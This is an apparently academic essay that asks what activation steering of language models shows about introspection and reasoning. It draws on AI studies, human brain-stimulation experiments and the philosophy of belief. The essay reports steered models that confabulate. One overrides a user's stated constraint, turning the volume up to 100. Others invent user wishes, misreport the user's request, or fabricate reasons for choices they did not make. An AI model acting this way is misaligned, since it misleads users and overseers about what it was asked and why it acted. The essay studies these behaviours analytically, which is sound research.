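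A model that reports an injected thought may not be detecting a change to its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they injected nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers added prompt manipulation as a possible answer, the models still couldn't tell the two apart. A general sensitivity to anything unusual would explain this. Singh and colleagues point out that a program could pass the original test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large.

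They also acknowledge that a system could monitor its own thoughts without knowing where they came from. People often can't say whether an idea was their own or something they read. The confusion is therefore good evidence that these models don't specifically detect steering, but weaker evidence that they have no access to their own states.

### Recovering in the middle of an answer

A model might correct a steered thought without being asked about it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain how to do things such as calculate a probability, while steering them with an unrelated feature at every token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was steered with a feature for positions of the human body. It began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!"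 and started again. The second attempt was mostly about probability, though it also brought in Snell's law, a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved in 3.8%. The other four models, all smaller, recovered in less than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. The team then found 26 features that distinguish answers that fit the question from answers that don't. Suppressing them reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Suppressing random features that were similarly active did not reduce recoveries, so the 26 features seem to contribute, but most restarts still happened when they were suppressed.

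To test whether the model was responding to the steering itself or just to the text it had written, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings to the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched test. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. The text alone is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes the model less likely to restart and less likely to succeed when it does.

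Lindsey's definition of introspection excludes anything a model could infer from its own output, so this doesn't qualify. But it may be more relevant to reasoning than a correct report of an injected thought. A mathematician who rereads her proof and crosses out a line is revising her reasoning, even though she is examining the page and not her own mind. Llama-3.3-70B had a good reason to abandon its first attempt, which didn't answer the question, but it rarely acted on that reason.

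After a restart, the steered model stayed on topic better than the researchers expected, and its new text scored 54.5 out of 100 for relevance. When they instead gave the model an on-topic beginning of the same length, its continuation scored 30.4, and without any beginning it scored 8.7. They suggest that something besides the recent text may be helping the model resist the steering. However, they appear to have selected these 447 restarts because the model had recovered in them, while the comparison included continuations that went badly, so selection may explain some of the gap.

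Telling the model to stop and get back on track when it went off-topic raised the restart rate to 31.7%. Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

### Reasons for someone else's choice

Steered models carry on and justify the result far more often than they recover. When a user asked for a song, one steered model wrote that the request was about playing music, not the volume, and then turned the volume up to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues classify this as overriding a constraint, in which a model acknowledges a problem and then dismisses it for a weak reason. In other cases, steered models invented facts about what the user wanted, or argued for the new decision with no visible conflict.

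Writing out its reasoning seems to have made Qwen3-4B easier to steer, even though the extra steps should have given it a chance to catch the error. At the strongest setting on one benchmark, steering the model towards using a tool changed 62% of its decisions when it wrote out its reasoning and 29% when it didn't. The researchers kept steering throughout, so the longer answers also gave the steering more time to work. Other reasoning models may be harder to steer. When Cox and colleagues repeated their steering experiments on one, few of its answers changed.

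A model may be unable to notice a change to its internal state if it would have to check against that same state. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an intervention that changes a model's internal record of what the user asked without changing the prompt. The model then confidently misreports the request in its chain of thought and defends the false version. It can access the prompt's original wording only through its activations.

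Models also invent reasons without steering. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports a game in which a model is supposed to have made a secret choice. When the researchers picked the choice at random and then inserted it into the conversation, the model's explanation fitted whatever had been picked. When they supplied both a choice and a reason beforehand, the model gave that reason. A model can therefore report a real reason when one has been recorded, but otherwise it invents one just as fluently.

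People do something similar. In one experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. The researchers then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Some mentioned details that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

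Lindsey's test with "bread" is a close parallel, but without an injection, the models did better than these people, since they usually disowned the word. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, because two faces can look alike, whereas "bread" is a bizarre response to an unrelated sentence. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a more direct adaptation for 15 language models, in which the experimenter thanks a model for preferring the response it had rejected. But the model can catch the switch by rereading its real choice in the conversation, while a person has to rely on memory.

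People in the choice blindness experiment defended choices they hadn't made, yet they could certainly reason. It is therefore hard to argue that a system can't reason just because it defends conclusions that someone else planted.

### Odd thoughts and bad reasons

Detecting an injected thought is different from judging whether a thought supports a conclusion. Someone can see that an argument is invalid without noticing anything unusual about her mind, and can notice an intrusive thought without assessing any argument. The taking condition concerns the relation between premises and a conclusion. A model that can tell only that something is odd, and guesses "apple", can't be assessing what the thought supports, because it doesn't know what the thought is.

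The experiments so far can't separate the two abilities, because the injected thoughts were both foreign and irrelevant. To separate them, researchers would have to vary a thought's origin and its quality independently. In the problem about Oliver's kiwis, for example, doubling Friday's number is a good step and subtracting the five small kiwis is a bad one. Researchers could steer a model towards either step, or wait for the model to take it unprompted. A system that detects odd activations and one that assesses reasons should then object in different cases:

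| Step | Detects odd activations | Assesses reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Good, unprompted | Accepts | Accepts |
| Good, injected | Objects | Accepts |
| Bad, unprompted | Accepts | Objects |
| Bad, injected | Objects | Objects |

The objection would also have to change the answer. If a model wrote that the small kiwis still count but gave 185 anyway, the objection would have had no effect on its answer. If it corrected the answer to 190, researchers could suppress the features behind the objection and see whether the error came back, much as McKenzie and colleagues did with restarts. They would also need to reword the problem, since a model could have learned to object to one familiar trick without being able to judge more generally whether a step is relevant.

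## What steerability implies about reasoning

Steering can be used to argue either that language models reason or that they don't, but the two arguments rely on different kinds of steering, and each claims more than its evidence supports. A sceptic could argue that models don't reason because adding a list of numbers to a model's activations can change its answer. On this view, the model can't have had a reason for the new answer, and perhaps it never had one for the old answer either. Someone who thinks that models do reason could point to the swap of Texas for California, after which Haiku answered "Sacramento". The model seemed to follow what its premises implied, even though a researcher had supplied one of them.

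### Holding a conclusion for a reason

The sceptic's argument has five steps:

1. A thinker reasons to a conclusion only if she holds it for a reason.
2. When researchers steer a model to a conclusion, the added vector causes it.
3. An added vector is not a reason.
4. So the model did not reason to that conclusion.
5. The same network produces the model's unsteered conclusions, so it does not reason to those either.

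The first step uses the basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002), this relation holds between a reason and a belief when a person holds the belief for that reason. Bondy and Carter, in *Well-Founded Belief*, point out that people often have good reasons for a belief but hold it for bad ones. A juror may have heard conclusive evidence of guilt and still believe that the defendant is guilty only because she dislikes his face. Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, adds that a person knows what she infers only if she believes it for a good reason.

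*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that the outputs of language models systematically lack this relation. Its evidence is that models sometimes act correctly but explain the action wrongly, and sometimes diagnose a problem correctly but fail to fix it. Neither pattern is enough to prove this. When Haiku adds 36 and 59 by one method but describes another, its answer may well still rest on the method it used. And a model that fails to fix a problem may still have had good reasons for its diagnosis, as a doctor may when she can't cure a disease.

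One belief can cause another without being the reason for it. When the man drops his coffee on seeing Aline, his belief that he sees her causes his belief about the stain but isn't his reason for it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and it is a problem for causal theories, which say that a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes the belief. Blake-Turner reports that these theories remain popular and that their defenders have begun to appeal to dispositions to solve the problem. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes three alternatives. A belief might rest on a reason if the reason seems to the person to be a good one, if she would tend to give up the belief on losing the reason, or if she would cite the reason when asked.

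A steering vector may produce a conclusion without going through anything that supports it, which can make steering look like a deviant cause. A vector can also introduce a premise that can then lead the model to the conclusion. In the second step of the argument, the sceptic treats these cases as the same because the vector causes the conclusion in both.

McCain (2012) offers a way to separate them. His theory of basing uses the interventionist account of causation, on which, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first while holding other things fixed would change the second. Philosophers can only imagine such interventions on people's beliefs, but researchers can perform them on a model. A single change is not enough, however. If the man had seen a stranger instead of Aline, he would not have believed that his shirt was stained, so his belief about the shirt depends on his belief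 about Aline. The deviance appears only if we also hold the cup steady, because he then sees Aline but doesn't form the belief about the shirt. Likewise, to find out whether a model's answer is based on a premise, researchers have to change the premise and also block the other ways steering could affect the answer.

A sceptic might object that steering changes activations, which are the wrong kind of thing for a belief to be based on. Moore (2023) argues that beliefs cannot be based on brain processes, because basing is a relation between mental states. If he is right, changing activations can't establish basing unless someone also shows that the activations amount to beliefs, or something like them. But the same is true of changing neural activity, and people still hold beliefs for reasons.

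That leaves the fifth step, from steered conclusions to all conclusions.

### Steering people

Electrical stimulation of the brain can make people move, and some of them then explain why they moved. Delgado's *Physical Control of the Mind* describes a patient with an electrode in the internal capsule, a bundle of nerve fibres deep in the brain. When the current was on, the patient's head turned and the body slowly followed, as if the patient were looking for something. Delgado repeated this six times over two days. The patient thought the movement was spontaneous and always had a reasonable explanation, such as "I am looking for my slippers" or "I heard a noise".

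As with choice blindness, this doesn't mean the patient, who had presumably weighed up whether to have the operation, couldn't reason. The fifth step is invalid because outside interference with one conclusion doesn't show how a system reaches its others.

Other patients notice the interference. Another of Delgado's patients could not keep his fingers straight against the current and remarked, "I guess, Doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will." *Intrusive Thoughts Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation during Stereo-Electroencephalography* (Popa, Donos and colleagues, 2016) describes three epilepsy patients who had intrusive thoughts during stimulation of the prefrontal region. One described a thought that seemed to come from nowhere. Another was listing words when the idea of leaving replaced the word in her mind. She could return to the task once the current stopped. People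 may also misjudge where a thought came from. *Brain stimulation and elicited memories* (Sjöberg, 2022) discusses the hypothesis that the flashbacks some patients report are new mental events that they mistake for memories. So failing to recognise a steered thought as foreign doesn't set a model apart from people.

Experiments on monkeys come closer to replacing a premise, because stimulating neurons affected the monkeys' decisions much as evidence would have. *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes one in which monkeys judged which way something was moving and could sometimes opt out for a small but certain reward. Weak currents in a visual area that responds to motion biased their choices towards the direction to which the stimulated neurons respond most strongly. The currents also affected the monkeys' confidence, measured by how often they opted out, much as a real change in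 the motion plus a little noise would have.

Cicmil, Cumming and colleagues (2015), in *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions*, found that stimulating this area shifted the monkeys' choices less when more reward was at stake. Researchers could run a similar test on language models by adding the same vector to many prompts while varying how strongly each prompt supports the other answer. If good evidence against the steered answer made steering less effective, the model would be combining the vector with other considerations, as the monkeys seem to have done.

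Researchers even use brain stimulation to study reasoning. Fresnoza, Büsche and colleagues (2024), in *Partially dissociative role of the left inferior frontal gyrus*, applied weak currents to two frontal areas to test what each contributes to deduction and to induction. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* describes an experiment that inhibited a language area and another frontal area with magnetic pulses to test whether deduction relies on the mechanisms that process grammar. The researchers in both studies assumed that people reason and investigated which parts of the brain they use to do it.

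Models are far easier to steer than people, and a sceptic could take this as evidence that they don't reason. Delgado thought it very unlikely that he could use electrical stimulation to make an animal open a gate, whereas researchers can make a model end a line of verse with a chosen word. But this difference has a lot to do with access, since researchers can read and change every activation in a model and nobody has such tools for the brain. People would still reason if surgeons had them, so being easy to steer doesn't rule out reasoning.

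The comparison does not support the claim that models reason, though. We have plenty of other evidence that people reason, but whether models do is still in dispute.

### The electrode argument

Gottlieb and colleagues also use an electrode example, but to make a more neutral point. They imagine an array of electrodes that makes someone think of food whenever she tries to solve an equation. They argue that this would tell us nothing about how she thought before, because it would alter inferences and associations alike. For this reason, they set aside changes to a model's temperature. They do not discuss steering, but in a footnote they set aside some newer methods, such as model editing, and suspect that a similar analysis would apply.

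Their argument seems to cover the simplest kind of steering. A vector that makes a model start with "Let" regardless of the problem resembles the electrodes that cause thoughts of food. Such a vector would work equally well on a model that infers and on one that associates.

Replacing a premise differs from modulating a transition, which for Gottlieb and colleagues means breaking it, so that the thinker no longer moves to the second thought when she has the first. Swapping Texas for California leaves the model's weights unchanged, along with whatever led from Texas to Austin. The model continues its ordinary processing from another starting point. Suppose electrodes made the woman from the rain example believe that her street has a roof, and she then put on sandals. We would learn something about how she chooses shoes, but not about how she normally forms beliefs about roofs.

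We still wouldn't know whether she had inferred anything, because a learned association between roofs and sandals would have the same result. So a single replacement shows what the next step depends on, but not whether that step is an inference or an association.

Steering a model can be hard to distinguish from giving it evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) explains steering in terms of the odds that a model gives one concept over its alternative. Suppose a model gives "plausible" a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A steering vector that multiplies the odds by 16 makes them 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A persuasive message from the user could change the odds by the same amount, so the change alone doesn't show whether the model had a reason for it.

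Pushing and replacing can still differ in practice. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* compares its intervention, which gives a model a false record of the user's request, with an ordinary steering vector. At low strength the vector left the answer on the true topic, and when it was strong enough to change the topic, it took the activations outside their natural range. An experiment that relies on such a strong push is more like the electrodes and less like a test of the model's usual thinking.

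### When the conclusion follows the premise

The argument for reasoning is that if replacing a premise changes the conclusion as the content requires, the process must be sensitive to that content. This inference is sound, and it rules out some sceptical views, such as the view that a model only continues familiar strings of words. If that were so, replacing a premise that appears nowhere in the text should not lead to the answer that the new premise implies. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss theories, inspired by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, on which an internal state represents something only if it helps to produce the system's behaviour. Successful replacements are good evidence that this condition holds.

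Even a pocket calculator is sensitive to content, however. If someone changes the number in its memory from 48 to 50 and then subtracts six, the display shows 44 instead of 42. The calculator also applies one general procedure to every number, which is more than the evidence establishes for most language models, yet few people would say that it reasons. Someone who thinks that a successful replacement is sufficient for reasoning has to accept that the calculator reasons a little, or say what else is necessary.

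As with the Othello network, the result also leaves open whether the model gets from premise to conclusion by one general rule or many narrow ones. A model that had only memorized the 50 states and their capitals would pass every test that swaps one state for another. Memorization is less plausible for arithmetic. If the bakery's total can be anything from 10 to 99 and it sells one to nine rolls, the model would have to memorize 810 combinations. Successful tests on more combinations, especially ones that are rare in ordinary text, make a general procedure more likely but don't prove there is one.

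The result also doesn't show that a model takes the premise to support the conclusion, because a model that can't reject a bad step might follow a replaced premise just as reliably as one that can.

### Steering that starts the written steps

Whether a steered text is reasoned depends largely on where researchers apply the steering. In the bakery problem, suppose they tell the model to answer directly but steer the first token, and instead of a number it writes, "Let's find the total. Six times eight is 48. 48 minus six is 42." The vector caused the model to start writing out the steps, but it contains nothing about 48 or 42. Similarly, if an alarm clock wakes a mathematician and she then proves a theorem, the alarm helped cause the proof, but it is not one of her reasons for believing the theorem.

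Researchers could check whether the model uses the written steps to reach its answer by changing "48" to "50" in the text and letting the model continue without steering. If it writes 44, the answer depends on the written total. If it writes 42, it must have reached the answer in some other way or corrected the total.

If the steered model writes 44, its text is as reasoned as what the same model writes after a step-by-step prompt. Someone who thinks the prompted text is reasoned has no grounds to deny that the steered text is too. But the result gives no new reason to change her mind to a sceptic who doubts that even the prompted text is reasoned.

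Written steps don't always help a model reach the answer, even on logic problems. In tests by Cox and colleagues, writing out steps raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction from 65.4% to 89.6%, while the smaller Gemma 2 2B got about 62% with or without them. Making the smaller model write steps would produce similar-looking text, but there is little sign that the text would help it reach the answer.

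### Steering that supplies a false premise

The Othello network is a clear example. In Othello, a player must place a piece so that a line of her opponent's pieces lies between it and another of her own. Suppose three squares at the edge of the board hold a white piece, another white piece and nothing, in that order, and it is Black's turn. Looking only at this line, Black may not play on the empty square. If researchers flip the first piece to black in the network's activations, the move becomes legal on the altered board, because the second piece would then lie between two black ones. The move is still illegal on the real board. Millière and Buckner report that the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

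The network had no good reason to represent the first piece as black, but given that representation, its move was the right one. As in the rain example, a false premise doesn't prevent an inference. The conclusion is based on the premise, and only the premise lacks a proper basis. The sceptic's argument leaves out this step by linking the vector directly to the conclusion.

If the network's ordinary moves result from reasoning, so does the steered move, because the same processing leads from the board to the move. Whether the ordinary moves do result from reasoning depends on the account of reasoning, since the network seems to rely on many local rules. Likewise, if the model reaches the answer "Austin" by reasoning, it also reaches the steered answer "Sacramento" by reasoning.

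### Steering that fixes the answer

When the model called Messi a basketball player, the answer probably came first and the model then produced a premise to fit it. The vector came from the difference between questions that the model went on to answer "plausible" and those it went on to answer "implausible". Cox and colleagues report that such directions tend to correspond to general concepts, like "impossible" in the questions about anachronisms, rather than to particular facts. The same vector pushes every sentence about sport towards "plausible", but each answer needs a different false statement to support it.

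If so, the answer doesn't depend on the stated premise, and the model didn't reason the way its text suggests. This also supports Boghossian's view that a thinker's actual reason may differ from the one she would cite.

Steering may instead have changed the steps, which then changed the answer. Cox and colleagues argue against this by pointing to other outputs, in which the model states true premises and still gives the steered answer. The written steps can't have supported those answers. But those outputs don't show what happened in the Messi example, since the same vector could work differently on different questions. They also acknowledge that the vector may have directly influenced the choice of the final answer.

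Delgado had the same difficulty with the patient who was looking for slippers. He couldn't tell whether the current had caused a movement that the patient then justified, or a hallucination that gave the patient a reason to look around. With a model, researchers could run two further tests. They could give the steered text to the unsteered model to see whether the false premise alone leads to "plausible". They could also correct the premise to say that Messi plays football and continue steering, to see whether the vector alone is enough. Each might be enough on its own. McCain counts such overdetermination, along with deviant chains, among the problems a causal theory of basing has to solve.

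Some examples are hard to classify even in principle. Esakkiraja and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Unsteered, the model called a search function. When the researchers steered it away from using tools, it wrote nearly three times as much before asking for more information. Its reasoning cited the example "New York, NY" in the function's description and raised the possible problem that the user hadn't named a state. The steering may have fixed the decision and left the model to produce a rationalization. But the researchers made the steering vector by contrasting cases where the model used a tool with cases where it didn't, and in about a third of the benchmark questions that don't call for a tool, the user has left something out. The vector may therefore have carried something like "information is missing", which would have given the model a false premise.

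The direction of steering also affected the kind of text the model wrote. Two other language models judged how steering had changed responses on the same benchmark. When steering pushed Qwen3-4B towards using tools, the judges agreed on 58 responses in which the decision had changed. In 53 of these, the model had invented facts or user wishes, since it has to make something up to justify an unsuitable tool. When steering pushed it away from tools, the judges agreed on 27 changed decisions. The most common change, found in 18 of them, was longer and more hesitant deliberation, since the model only has to find a fault to justify doing nothing.

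Cox and colleagues argue that to produce such a justification, the model has to select a falsehood that would make the conclusion appear supported, and they take this as evidence that its reasoning is intact. The argument has some merit. A lawyer whose client insists on pleading not guilty has to work out which claims would support the plea, although she didn't arrive at the plea by that reasoning. Similarly, a justification that fits may show that a model can tell which claims would support a conclusion, even when its steered answer doesn't rest on anything it wrote.

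### What each account makes of the results

In the table, "for" means evidence that the model reasoned to the conclusion in question, "against" means evidence that it did not, and "neither" means that the result should not change anyone's mind. Where steering fixes an answer, evidence against reasoning applies only to that answer.

| Account of reasoning | Starting the written steps | Replacing a premise | Fixing the answer |
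|---|---|---|---|
| Taking condition | Neither: steps can produce an answer without the model taking them to support it | Against if the conclusion ignores the premise; neither if it follows | Against if the text only justifies the answer; for if the model rejects the answer because the premises don't support it |
| Bare inferential transition | Neither: better answers don't reveal a built-in rule | For if the premises have a sentence-like structure inside the model and any content works; against if only familiar content works and nothing interfered | Against: steering is an intervening factor |
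| Computation that does not depend on content | For if the steps also work on unfamiliar subjects; neither if only familiar problems improve | For if unfamiliar content works; against if only familiar content does | Neither: a general procedure may have produced the justification |
| Buckner's categorisation | For if the steps adapt to changes in context; neither if they follow a fixed template | For, even if many narrow rules do the work, provided that they respond to context; against if context makes no difference | Against if the model ignores the context; for if contrary evidence weakens the steering |
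| Interpretationism | For if the answers become more consistent; against if they conflict with the steps | For if the rest of the conversation fits the new premise; against if it doesn't | Against if the text and the answer conflict; neither if together they make a coherent mistake |
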